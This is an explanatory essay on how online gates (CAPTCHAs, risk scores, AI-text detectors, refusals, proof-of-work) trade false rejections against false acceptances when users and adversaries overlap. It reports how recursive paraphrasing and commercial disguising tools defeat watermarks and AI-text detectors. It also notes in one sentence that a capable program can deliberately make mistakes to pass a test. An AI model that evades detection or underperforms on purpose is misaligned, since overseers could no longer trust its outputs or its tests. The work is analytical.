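# Telling legitimate users from capable adversaries when their abilities overlap

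## Gates, the people they are meant to sort, and the CAPTCHA

Most online services let some visitors in and keep others out. A gate is any check that determines whether to admit a visitor or allow a single request. It may be based on what the visitor can do, who the visitor is, or how the visitor behaves. The gate with the longest public history is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites have used such tests since the late 1990s, and programs can now do most of the tasks in them. Companies that offer AI models now run gates of their own. They want to help an engineer secure a network and turn away someone planning to break into it, although the two may have the same skills and type the same words.

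The sign-up form of a free email service asks for a name and a password, and anyone who fills it in gets a mailbox. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) described programs that signed up for thousands of these accounts every minute. The operator could not tell these sign-ups from honest ones by the form, because a program can type a name as well as a person can. Yahoo therefore required visitors to type in a distorted word shown in a picture. Most people could read the word, and the programs of the time were worse at it.

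A legitimate user is anyone the operator intends to serve, here someone who wants a mailbox for ordinary mail. That includes a person who sends an AI agent to fill in the form, if the operator allows agents. An adversary is someone who wants access for a use the operator is trying to prevent, such as a spammer who needs ten thousand sender addresses. The sign-up program is only the spammer's tool, and another spammer might not use one.

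A gate makes a false rejection when it stops a legitimate user and a false acceptance when it lets an adversary through. Overlap is the extent to which legitimate users and adversaries produce the same scores or signals at the gate, and the more there is, the harder it is for an operator to avoid both errors at once. For example, a person with poor eyesight may read distorted words less well than a good text-reading program, in which case no pass mark admits the person and stops the program.

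Rangers in Yosemite National Park in California ran into both errors with rubbish bins. Mair's *How humans learned to live with bears* quotes Rachel Mazur, the park's chief of wildlife, on supposedly bear-proof bins that failed because bears worked out how to open them, or because people did not understand how to use them. According to KQED's *A Brief History of Bear-Proofing In Yosemite*, the rangers kept changing the latches on their food lockers as bears learned each design. Tests of portable food canisters showed that people would not bother with anything that took more than two hand motions.

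A popular saying about these bins is that the smartest bears and the dumbest tourists overlap in intelligence. Schneier on Security's *Human/Bear Security Trade-Off* (2006) credits it to an unnamed park ranger, and KSL's *Have You Seen This?* calls the story possibly apocryphal. The Schneier on Security post adds that bears are also more patient than tourists and will work at a bin for hours, which a tourist won't do.

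### Three sorting tasks

Operators use gates to tell people from programs, authorised users from unauthorised ones, and visitors who mean well from those who mean harm. These are three different jobs, but they are easy to confuse.

Von Ahn and colleagues list several uses for CAPTCHAs, including a suggestion by Benny Pinkas and Tomas Sander to put them in front of password systems so that a program cannot try every possible password. On a bank's login page with both checks, the CAPTCHA tells people from programs, and the password is evidence that the visitor is the account holder. A thief who has bought the right password can pass both checks by hand. Neither check can identify an account holder who logs in to launder money.

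Some programs are also legitimate visitors. Most websites want search engines to find them, so they welcome the programs that search engines send to read their pages. A test that stopped every program would stop those too. A site that does not want such visits can put a tag in its pages asking programs to stay out. Large companies generally respect the tag, as von Ahn and colleagues observe, though nothing forces them to.

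Von Ahn and colleagues describe a poll from November 1999, in which the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Slashdot recorded voters' network addresses to stop anyone voting twice, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that got past this check and voted thousands of times. Students at MIT wrote their own program the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust an online poll unless only humans can vote in it. This is true but incomplete, because the students were human. A CAPTCHA would have limited them to the votes they could enter by hand, which might still have been a lot. The poll needed a limit of one vote per person, which is a rule about authorisation.

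A test of ability helps only with telling people from programs. How well someone reads distorted text doesn't show whether they are entitled to an account, which depends on their dealings with the operator, or what they will do with a mailbox, which depends on plans the operator cannot see. A harder test does not obviously help, since a competent attacker would probably pass even an exam in network security meant to admit only professionals. Even for telling people from programs, the test works only while the two differ in the ability it measures.

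### The idea behind the CAPTCHA

The first known proposal is *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript by Moni Naor, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Most accounts date it to 1996. Naor suggested that a web service set each visitor a problem before processing a request. People should find the problem easy, but the best known programs should fail on a fair share of cases, though not necessarily all. One of the uses he had in mind was preventing junk mail.

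The manuscript contained no working test. The search engine AltaVista built the first one to stop programs from automatically submitting web pages to it, and its engineers applied for a patent in 1998. The test showed slightly distorted characters. Von Ahn and colleagues say that it worked well in practice, but that AltaVista meant it to defeat only off-the-shelf software for reading printed text. The four researchers, three at Carnegie Mellon and one at IBM, introduced the notion of a CAPTCHA, or "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", in 2000 and formally defined it in their 2003 paper.

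The definition of a CAPTCHA uses three numbers, α, β and η. At least a share α of people must pass the test with probability greater than β. Any program that passes with probability greater than η must yield a solution to some problem that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. For example, if α is 0.95, β is 0.9 and η is 0.01, at least 95% of people must pass more than 90% of the time, and any program that passes more than 1% of the time must yield a solution to such a problem.

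This definition does not protect the remaining share of people, 1 − α. Von Ahn and colleagues note that colour-blind visitors may do badly on a test that depends on colours, and they accept that a test of sight or hearing cannot serve someone who lacks that sense. Some false rejection was therefore part of the design from the start. The limit on programs is an assumption about the state of research. Von Ahn and colleagues argue that nobody could prove it, at least if the human brain counts as a kind of program, because the brain passes the test.

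Much encryption relies on a similar assumption, that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. If factoring improves, cryptographers can switch to larger numbers. A hard AI problem can't be scaled up in this way, so von Ahn and colleagues propose repeating the test instead. If the best program passes one time in ten, it will pass two tests in a row only one time in a hundred. People are also more likely to fail at least once in a longer series, so the operator sets m rounds and admits anyone who passes more than k of them. As long as there is any gap between β and η, enough rounds will make it as rare as the operator likes to admit a program or reject a person whom the definition covers.

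The number of rounds needed to tell people from programs grows, at worst, roughly in proportion to 1/(β − η)². If people pass 90% of rounds and programs pass 10%, the gap β − η is 0.8. If programs improve to 80%, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the formula gives 64 times as many rounds, which nobody would complete for a free email account. If there is no gap, adding rounds doesn't help.

### The "win-win" argument

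Von Ahn and colleagues did not expect any one test to last. They wrote that many AI researchers believed all hard AI problems would eventually be solved. A program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik could already pass Yahoo's test about four times in five. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation" because either nobody breaks a CAPTCHA and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

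The argument explains why the test's code and data must be public, with only the random choices behind each puzzle hidden, a requirement that would otherwise seem odd for a security device. The example given is a test that mixes paragraphs from a secret book with paragraphs written by a computer and asks whether each one makes sense. This test might well keep programs out, but anyone who got hold of the book could beat it without advancing AI.

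When a CAPTCHA is broken, AI research benefits, but the website that relied on the test loses its gate. Von Ahn and colleagues answer that the website can switch to another problem. An encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, whereas a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time a visitor takes to answer, so a program written next year cannot affect this year's sign-ups. This is a good answer as long as there is another problem that people solve better than programs and for which a computer can produce fresh examples with their solutions. Even in 2003, such problems were hard to find outside sight and hearing. Programs were about as good at understanding text as at generating it, which left little room for a text-based test, and they had already overtaken people on one well-known family of visual logic puzzles.

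An adversary can also pass a CAPTCHA without solving an AI problem, by paying people to read the words. A solver service is a business that passes CAPTCHAs for a fee, using paid people, software or both. When an adversary hires one that uses people, the adversary gets past the website's test without advancing AI research.

### From distorted words to risk scores

Distorted text remained the usual form of CAPTCHA for about a decade. The best-known version was reCAPTCHA, which Luis von Ahn and others launched in 2007 and Google bought in 2009. According to The Next Web's *Meet Google's ambitious new CAPTCHA* (2014), Google began to move away from distorted text after finding that its own software could read it with 99.8% accuracy and concluding that other people's software could too.

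Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, announced the replacement, a checkbox that asked visitors whether they were robots. Any program can tick a box, so Google relied more on other signals it collected about the visit, which were often enough to decide. When they were not, the visitor still got a puzzle. Security Affairs' *New Google API simplifies the reCAPTCHA experience* describes the mobile version, which shows a sample picture above a grid of nine images and asks the visitor to pick all that match. The 2003 paper already included an image puzzle, which shows a distorted picture of an animal and offers twenty possible names for it.

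Google's *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) reported that by 2018 about half of users got through with a single click. The new version has no puzzle or box to tick. It gives the website a risk score, a number that a bot defence computes from signals such as the visitor's browser, account and behaviour. Google advised websites to install it on several pages and label the main steps a visitor takes, so that it could look at behaviour across the whole visit.

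The website now decides what to do with the score. Liu suggests letting visitors above a threshold straight through and giving the rest a further check, such as a code sent to a phone. A website can also combine the score with data Google cannot see, such as a customer's past purchases, or use it to train its own model. Raising the threshold leads to more false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

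A risk score hardly fits the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because it isn't based on an agreed hard problem and Google keeps its workings secret. Someone who gets past it may have learned only how to look like an ordinary customer, so the "win-win" argument no longer applies. The score is also based on how users behave rather than on a skill such as reading a distorted word.

### AI safeguards as gates

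Telling people from programs often doesn't help a company that offers an AI model identify legitimate users, because many of its paying customers reach the model through programs. The harder cases are dual-use requests, which are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why. A request to find the weak spot in server software may come from the engineer who has to repair it or from someone who wants to break in.

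Several common safeguards work like gates. A refusal sorts by the content of the request. The model, or a second program that screens its traffic, declines what looks likely to do harm. A rate limit sorts by volume, capping how much one account can ask for in an hour or a day. Identity verification, which banks call "know your customer", sorts by who the visitor is, by checking a government document, a face or an employer. With restricted access, the developer opens a model only to people or organisations on a list.

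None of these gates detects intent. Refusal comes closest, but it relies mostly on the text of the conversation, which an adversary can write as an engineer would. Identity verification and restricted access establish who is authorised, but the developer still has to trust those people to mean well and not share their logins. A rate limit separates adversaries from legitimate users only if adversaries need more requests.

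## How overlap in ability raises a gate's error rates

Suppose a website gives every visitor the same test, turns the result into a score and admits anyone above a threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate users who score below the threshold, and the false acceptance rate is the share of adversaries who score above it. If the threshold lies in the range where the two groups' scores overlap, raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

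An operator who demands a perfect score will reject some legitimate users, because they make mistakes too. *Expected loss analysis of thresholded authentication protocols in noisy conditions* (2010) describes logins in which the user answers a series of challenges and noise corrupts some of the answers. An attacker has to guess and makes more errors on average. The system accepts anyone whose total error stays below a threshold, so a lucky guesser sometimes gets in.

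In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best rule for this kind of decision. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a legitimate user gets a given score divided by the probability that an adversary gets it. The gate admits visitors whose ratio is above a cutoff. Whatever cutoff the operator chooses, no other gate using the same score has a lower false acceptance rate at the same false rejection rate.

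How low the two errors can go together depends on the total variation distance between the curves. To find it, take the set of scores on which the groups differ most, and subtract the share of adversaries who land in that set from the share of legitimate users who do. The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if no score ever occurs in both groups. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state the resulting bound, which they take from the statistician Lucien Le Cam:

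false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The proof starts from the set of scores that a gate of this kind admits. The share of legitimate users in that set is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and the share of adversaries in it is the false acceptance rate. By definition, the difference between these shares can't exceed the total variation distance, so the two error rates must add up to at least 1 minus that distance. A likelihood-ratio gate with its cutoff at 1 reaches this bound. Schnell (2026) stresses in *Who Wrote This?* that the overlap is a property of what the operator observes. Better software can bring a gate closer to the bound, but the operator has to observe something else to go beyond it.

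### A worked example

This example assumes that both groups' scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation. To accept 95% of legitimate users, the operator sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below their mean. If that mean is 3 standard deviations above the adversaries' mean, the threshold is 1.355 standard deviations above the adversaries' mean, and about 9% of adversaries pass.

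| Separation between the means | False acceptance when 95% of legitimate users pass | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 1 | 74% | 62% |
| 0 | 95% | 100% |

The last column is the bound, which an operator would reach by putting the threshold halfway between the means. Setting the threshold to admit 95% of legitimate users makes the total error slightly higher. Errors grow quickly as adversaries' ability approaches that of legitimate users. When the separation falls from 3 to 2, four times as many adversaries get in. At 0, the test can't distinguish the two groups, and the gate turns away one visitor in twenty at random.

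Adversaries can also be more able than legitimate users on average. If their mean ability is one standard deviation higher, the same gate admits 95% of users and 99.6% of adversaries. A stricter threshold makes this worse for users. For example, a threshold set at the users' mean stops half of them but only 16% of adversaries.

By the Neyman–Pearson rule, the operator should now admit the low scorers instead of the high scorers. This would work if adversaries did their best on every test, but a capable program can answer slowly or make mistakes on purpose. A weak visitor can't choose to do better, so a test that admits high scorers is harder to cheat. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes such a test, meant to admit only capable AI agents. It assumes that anyone who lacks the required abilities will rarely find the right answer within the time limit, but a person could pass by handing the test to an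 agent.

### When adversaries are rare

The share of stopped requests that come from adversaries depends on both the gate's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all requests that come from adversaries. Suppose the base rate is one in a thousand, and the gate is the one with separation 3. Out of a million requests, 1,000 come from adversaries, and the gate stops 912 of them. It also stops 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950 requests. Fewer than 2% of the requests it stops therefore come from adversaries.

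Schnell gives a similar example with essays. A detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and passes 95% of human-written ones. Its flags are correct about 16% of the time if 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time if half are.

If the website only asks stopped visitors for a code from their phone, 50,000 false rejections in a million requests may be tolerable, but not if it closes their accounts. The operator could lower the threshold until it rejects only 0.1% of legitimate requests. About a third of the requests it stops would then come from adversaries, but 54% of adversaries would get through.

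The false rejection rate also depends heavily on seemingly minor choices about what counts as a failure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, rarely labels a human essay "AI". If a reader also counts "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as AI use, the share of human essays wrongly flagged rises about tenfold.

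### Better solvers and repeated tries

So far each adversary has taken the test once, with whatever tool they had. Real adversaries can compare tools and choose the best. Suppose ten solving programs are on sale, and their scores follow the adversaries' curve in the example with separation 3. Each has a 9% chance of being good enough to pass, but there is a 60% chance that at least one is. If one is, and customers learn which, they can all buy it. False acceptance then rises from 9% to nearly 100%, although none of the programs has improved. It therefore makes sense that the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA limits the success of every program, including the best one. Most legitimate users can't choose in this way, because they take the test with their own eyes and ears.

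Adversaries can also try again. A program that passes one time in ten has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least once in 20 independent tries. A spammer who wants a mailbox doesn't mind the failures, unless the website limits the number of tries or makes each one take time or money. Tries aren't always independent, though, because a program that can't read a certain typeface will fail on it every time.

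Legitimate users gain less from retries, because most of them pass the first time. They are more likely to be rejected when they have to pass every check in a series. Someone who passes each check 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least one out of ten. A company that screens every message in a long conversation with an AI model can therefore reject many legitimate users even if each check is fairly accurate.

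### Who pays for a harder test

An average false rejection rate can hide large differences between people. Some legitimate users of the gate with separation 3 might score one standard deviation lower than the rest, perhaps because they have poor eyesight and the test uses pictures. If the gate rejects 5% of the majority, it will reject 26% of this group. If programs improve and the operator raises the threshold by one standard deviation in response, the gate will reject 26% of the majority and 64% of the lower-scoring group.

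A blind visitor can only guess at a picture test, so no useful threshold would help them. The 2003 definition leaves a share of people unprotected, so an operator could shut out every blind visitor and still meet it, as long as blind visitors made up less than that share.

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies the total variation bound to groups of students whose university checks their essays for AI writing. The share of a group's honest essays that the detector flags must be at least the share of AI essays it catches, minus the total variation distance between the group's writing and AI writing. Suppose one student in ten belongs to a group whose writing is within 0.05 of AI writing, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must then flag at least 75% of that group's honest essays. At a university with 10,000 students, this means at least 750 false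 accusations if each student in the group hands in one honest essay.

The university could insist that no student face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation. If the student whose writing is closest to AI writing is at a distance of 0.05, the detector could then catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument applies whenever a population is varied enough that some honest people resemble the adversary, even if AI models don't improve.

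Early detectors of AI-written text provide some evidence of this. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human. Schnell contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam. Those detectors were almost always right and showed no bias against non-native speakers. A detector made for one population and one task can avoid errors that a general one makes, but a public website has little control over who visits.

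### Adding up weak signals

An operator can combine several weak signals into a stronger test. A website, for example, can look at a visitor's browser, account age and typing rhythm. Suppose it adds up nine independent signals, each with a separation of 1. The distance between the means grows to 9, but the spread grows only to √9, or 3, because independent errors partly cancel out. The combined separation is therefore 9/3 = 3. A gate using any one of these signals would let in 74% of adversaries, while a gate using all nine would let in only 9%.

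Repeating a CAPTCHA, as the 2003 paper proposed, uses the same principle. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, by Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, studies this method. The method needs a proof because an attacker might do better by working on all the puzzles together than one at a time. According to *Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds*, the proof has to give an upper limit on the attacker's chance of solving more than a certain fraction of the puzzles.

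The square-root rule also depends on independence. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, nine of them give a combined separation of only 1.3, and adding more will never raise it above about 1.4. An operator can measure the correlations in its own data and look for signals that are less correlated.

An adversary who can copy the signals is harder to deal with. Someone who hires a person with an ordinary computer and an old account gets a normal browser, human typing and a plausible history in one purchase. If the adversary can copy all nine signals, each has a separation of 0, and so does the combination. If the adversary can copy only eight, the operator still has the ninth, with a separation of 1. Adding signals therefore helps only to the extent that copying one doesn't also give the adversary the others, and live tests of web defences are needed to find out how often it does.

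### The dispute over AI-text detection

Since 2023, researchers have argued about what the total variation bound means for software that detects AI-written text. A university, for example, might use this software as a gate to accept essays written by its students and stop essays written by a model. Flagging a human essay is a false rejection, and passing an AI essay is a false acceptance.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express the bound in terms of AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If T is the total variation distance between human and AI text, no detector can have an AUROC above 1/2 + T − T²/2, which is 0.68 at T = 0.2. A university that wants to catch 90% of AI essays while flagging 1% of human ones needs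 T to be at least 0.89.

The formula holds for any two distributions, but the prediction that detection would get harder depends on T shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this assumption intuitive but hard to verify, because there are far too many possible texts to measure T directly. They instead sorted words and word fragments into five classes, looked only at the sequence of classes, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text.

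They also tested deliberate evasion by having a second model rewrite AI text up to five times. One of the detectors they tried to evade looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its text. With that detector set to flag 1% of human passages, rewriting reduced its detection rate for AI passages from 99.3% to 9.7%. Most human raters still judged the rewritten passages to be of good quality.

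Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but point out that it applies to a single observation. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/T², as in the square-root rule for weak signals, so halving T quadruples it. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two texts from the same source. Posts that depend on each other, for example because they share a topic, carry less information, so the reader needs more of them.

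Schnell observes that the two results don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens as the distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence it takes to exploit the remaining difference. Which situation the operator is in matters a lot in practice. A lecturer with one essay can't collect a hundred more from the same source, and an adversary who runs an account can put every post through the same rewriting tool.

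In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) calculated how much editing makes machine text undetectable, however much of it is available. In their model, an editor replaces each word with some fixed probability and may choose any replacement. Suppose the machine is never more than 1.25 times as likely as a particular human writer to choose any given next word. Replacing 1 − 1/1.25 = 20% of words can then reproduce that writer's distribution exactly. At or above that rate, the worst-case error rates sum to at least 1 for every test and every length of text. Below it, some test has both error rates shrinking towards zero as the text gets longer. The model simplifies language a good deal, and the ideal edits would be difficult to find in practice, but it shows when collecting more samples stops helping.

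### Has AI text become like human text?

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that training pushes models towards the distribution of human text, so even the best detector's error rate must approach one half. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents, and its results suggest that this has not happened to ordinary AI text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with a simple prompt, and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Of the 9,687 human documents, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none.

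These figures also give a lower bound on the distance T, which can't be smaller than the detection rate minus the false positive rate. For a collection like this one, T must be about 0.97 or more. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, but the general-purpose models did just as well as Pangram's product. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check in which Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models without a mistake, although a sample of 200 can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

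The bound still holds, but the evidence so far mostly goes against the assumption that T would shrink. One possible reason is that companies train their models to be useful assistants rather than to write like a randomly chosen person.

An adversary, however, can disguise AI text before submitting it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 research abstracts and had a model either polish them or write new ones. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished abstracts, which many universities might consider legitimate. After the researchers ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a commercial disguising tool, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer. A student who had a model polish honest work was therefore more likely to be flagged than one who had it write everything and then used the tool. Karr and colleagues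 didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so some may have been useless to a cheat.

Disguise looks less effective against Pangram in other tests. *IdeaLens* (2026) compares plain and disguised AI texts across seven evaluations. Disguise lowered the detection rate of Pangram 4, a newer version, by only 4.9 percentage points on average, but it lowered that of another detector, EditLens-3B, by 42.6. The versions of Pangram, the disguising tools and the kinds of text all differ from those in the study by Karr and colleagues, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap between the two studies' Pangram results. An operator should be wary of accuracy figures from text that nobody tried to disguise, because a gate's error rates depend on the overlap between legitimate users and whatever adversaries choose to send.

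### When two people send the same request

That overlap can be complete. Suppose an engineer and an intruder use exactly the same words to ask an AI model to find the weak spot in the same server software. A gate that judges only the text gets the same input both times. If it lets this request through with probability p, it wrongly admits the intruder with probability p and wrongly stops the engineer with probability 1 − p. The two errors add up to 1 whatever p is, which matches the bound when the total variation distance is 0. A better classifier won't change this, and neither will a longer conversation if the two keep writing the same things.

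The company can still have a sensible policy, though it will treat the engineer and the intruder the same way. It can judge from the text what an answer would make possible, and estimate from the base rate how many senders are likely to misuse it. If one sender in a thousand is an intruder, refusing turns away 999 engineers for each intruder it stops. That may be justified if misuse could shut down a hospital, but probably isn't if the worst outcome is a defaced home page.

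To treat the engineer and the intruder differently, the company has to observe something besides the request. Schnell suggests that a lecturer who doubts an essay should question the student in person and let each answer guide the next question. This exposes students who don't understand what they handed in. An intruder who knows as much as the engineer can answer technical questions equally well and lie about the reason for the request. The company would need evidence that the intruder can't produce just by writing, such as proof of control over the server.

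## When cost, rate limits and one account per person can still separate users

A gate can reduce misuse without distinguishing legitimate users from adversaries, if it makes misuse unprofitable. Suppose opening a mailbox takes a dollar's worth of money or effort. A spammer who expects to earn ten cents from the mailbox before the operator closes it will stay away, but someone who wants it for years of ordinary mail will probably sign up.

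### When a cost separates two groups

Economists call this kind of sorting "screening", and one of its standard models is about hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Some applicants have a productivity of 1 and the others have a productivity of 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model.

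Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises anyone's wage by 1. That isn't worthwhile for less productive applicants if y\* is above 1, but it is for more productive ones as long as y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive applicants more without improving the sorting.

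If a unit of education costs a₁ for the less productive applicants and a₂ for the more productive ones, a requirement y\* separates the two groups only when 1/a₁ < y\* < 1/a₂. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, the range is 1 to 2. If the less productive applicants get better at studying and a₁ falls to 0.6, the range shrinks to 1.67 to 2. When a₁ equals a₂, no requirement works, because everyone faces the same choice and makes the same decision.

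A requirement can persist even if it doesn't separate people. Spence considers an employer who assumes that anyone without a required amount of education is unproductive. If half the applicants are productive and y units of education cost everyone y, all of them will meet a requirement of up to 0.5 units to avoid the low wage, so the employer won't learn who is productive. A website might keep a CAPTCHA for similar reasons after programs can solve it as cheaply as people can.

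Both of Spence's groups gain the same amount from passing, but visitors to a gate may not. Say that passing is worth v_A to an adversary and v_U to a legitimate user, and that each unit of the gate's requirement costs them a_A and a_U. A requirement y then separates them if

v_A/a_A < y < v_U/a_U

If adversaries and legitimate users are equally able (a_A = a_U), the gate can work only if legitimate users value each pass more than adversaries do. This is plausible for email, since a single spam message earns very little, but much less plausible for a request that helps someone break into a bank.

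### Charging computation for email

Moni Naor, whose manuscript later started the work on CAPTCHAs, had already proposed a gate of this kind with Cynthia Dwork in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992). The sender's computer would do a calculation for every message. The calculation should take moderate work and be easy for the recipient's computer to check, and doing many at once should not reduce the work needed for each.

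One of their candidates uses square roots. The sender's program turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number x. The program must then find a number whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by a large prime. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, every known method takes at least about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. The spammer can't reuse an answer for another recipient, because x depends on the recipient's address.

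If sending each message requires a ten-second calculation, someone who writes ten letters a day will hardly notice. A spammer with a million addresses would need 116 days on the same computer. Some bulk mail is welcome, so Dwork and Naor let a central authority use a secret shortcut to send approved mailings for a fee. Recipients can also exempt their regular correspondents. Both exceptions still require telling good senders from bad ones, but only for a minority of messages.

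Dwork and Naor weren't very worried that someone might find a way to do the calculation with less computation. They reasoned that a cheat who sent few messages would do little harm, and one who sent many would arouse suspicion. This is reasonable for junk mail, but not for a gate where getting through once is enough to do serious damage.

### How high the price would have to be

The best-known version of the idea is hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender tries strings until a scrambling function called a hash turns one of them into a number that starts with enough zeros. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how many seconds of this work would stop spam, and found that any amount high enough would also stop some ordinary senders.

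Laurie and Clayton began with a spammer who buys computers that each cost about $1 a day to run. Spammers then charged advertisers around 0.005 cents a message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if spam became harder to send. Advertisers could afford that price, because about 0.003% of recipients bought something and a mortgage lead was worth $50, so an advertiser could expect about 0.15 cents from each message. At 0.1 cents a message, a spammer who wants to clear $1 a day per machine after costs has to send 2,000 messages a day from each one. To keep the number below that, each message has to require 43 seconds of computation.

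Spammers can also use other people's computers. If they control a million of them, and spam is to fall to 1% of legitimate mail, each machine can send only 250 messages a day. That takes 346 seconds per message. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so both limits look generous until one considers how much senders differ. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

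| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers control a million stolen ones |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers over the limit, by daily count | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit, by hourly count | 5% | 13% |

The customer figures in the middle column allow for spammers buying machines that solve the puzzles four times as fast as ordinary ones. The hourly count is higher because a spammer's machines run all day, whereas many people switch on a computer, send their mail and switch it off. Even at these prices, spam for very profitable products would make money.

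In the condition above, a_A is very low for a spammer with stolen machines, because somebody else pays for the electricity. A legitimate sender has to use their own computer, so sending costs them more than it costs the spammer, which is the opposite of what screening needs. Only the low value of each spam message still helps the gate deter spammers.

### Charging some senders more than others

Most replies to Laurie and Clayton accepted their calculations but proposed requiring proof of work less often. Adam Back pointed out that they had ignored schemes that require work only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that this might change the calculation but would add a lot of complexity, and that proof of work could not be a complete solution by itself. Back was using hashcash to help good mail get past spam filters, without requiring it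 from everyone. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring work only for messages that a filter suspects.

*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) gives the most detailed reply. In its simulation, new senders must spend 350 seconds of computing time on each message until they have sent enough clean mail to qualify for a 10-second requirement. Each time a filter detects spam, the requirement goes back up for the sender's next 14 messages. With a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, spammers spend an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spend 52.

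The filter doesn't have to catch much spam. If it detected only 30%, a spammer would still almost never get through 14 messages in a row without a detection, and so would have to do nearly the full computation per message on average. But false alarms would also slow honest senders. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of their mail, they would have to do the full computation about half the time, which averages roughly three minutes per message. An honest newcomer who had to do the full computation for 14 messages would need 82 minutes of computing.

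This improves on a flat price, but it relies on the filter to separate spammers from honest senders. If spam looked exactly like honest mail, the filter would flag both equally often and everyone would pay the same. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* argues that proof of work still fails when attackers control many hijacked machines. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, a few large email providers with a lot of data brought most spam under control with machine learning and sender reputation, without a price per message.

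### Charging AI crawlers

Some websites are again making visitors' computers do extra work, this time to deter programs that copy sites for AI companies. The widely used tool Anubis makes a visitor's browser find a hash that starts with four zeros in base 16, which takes about 65,000 tries on average. Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), estimated that a free cloud computer could do this for about 11,500 websites in six minutes. At the time, each answer gave access to a site for a week by default. A site could require a new answer for every page, but people with old phones would then have to wait at every click.

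*Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) gives rough figures of 1.3 milliseconds to solve the puzzle in a purpose-built program and 130 milliseconds in an ordinary browser, so a legitimate reader spends about a hundred times as much computing time as a crawler that uses such a program. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced an option that also uses a lot of memory. This should narrow the gap, because memory speeds differ less between machines than processor speeds do, but it can't make a reader's computer cheaper to run than a crawler's.

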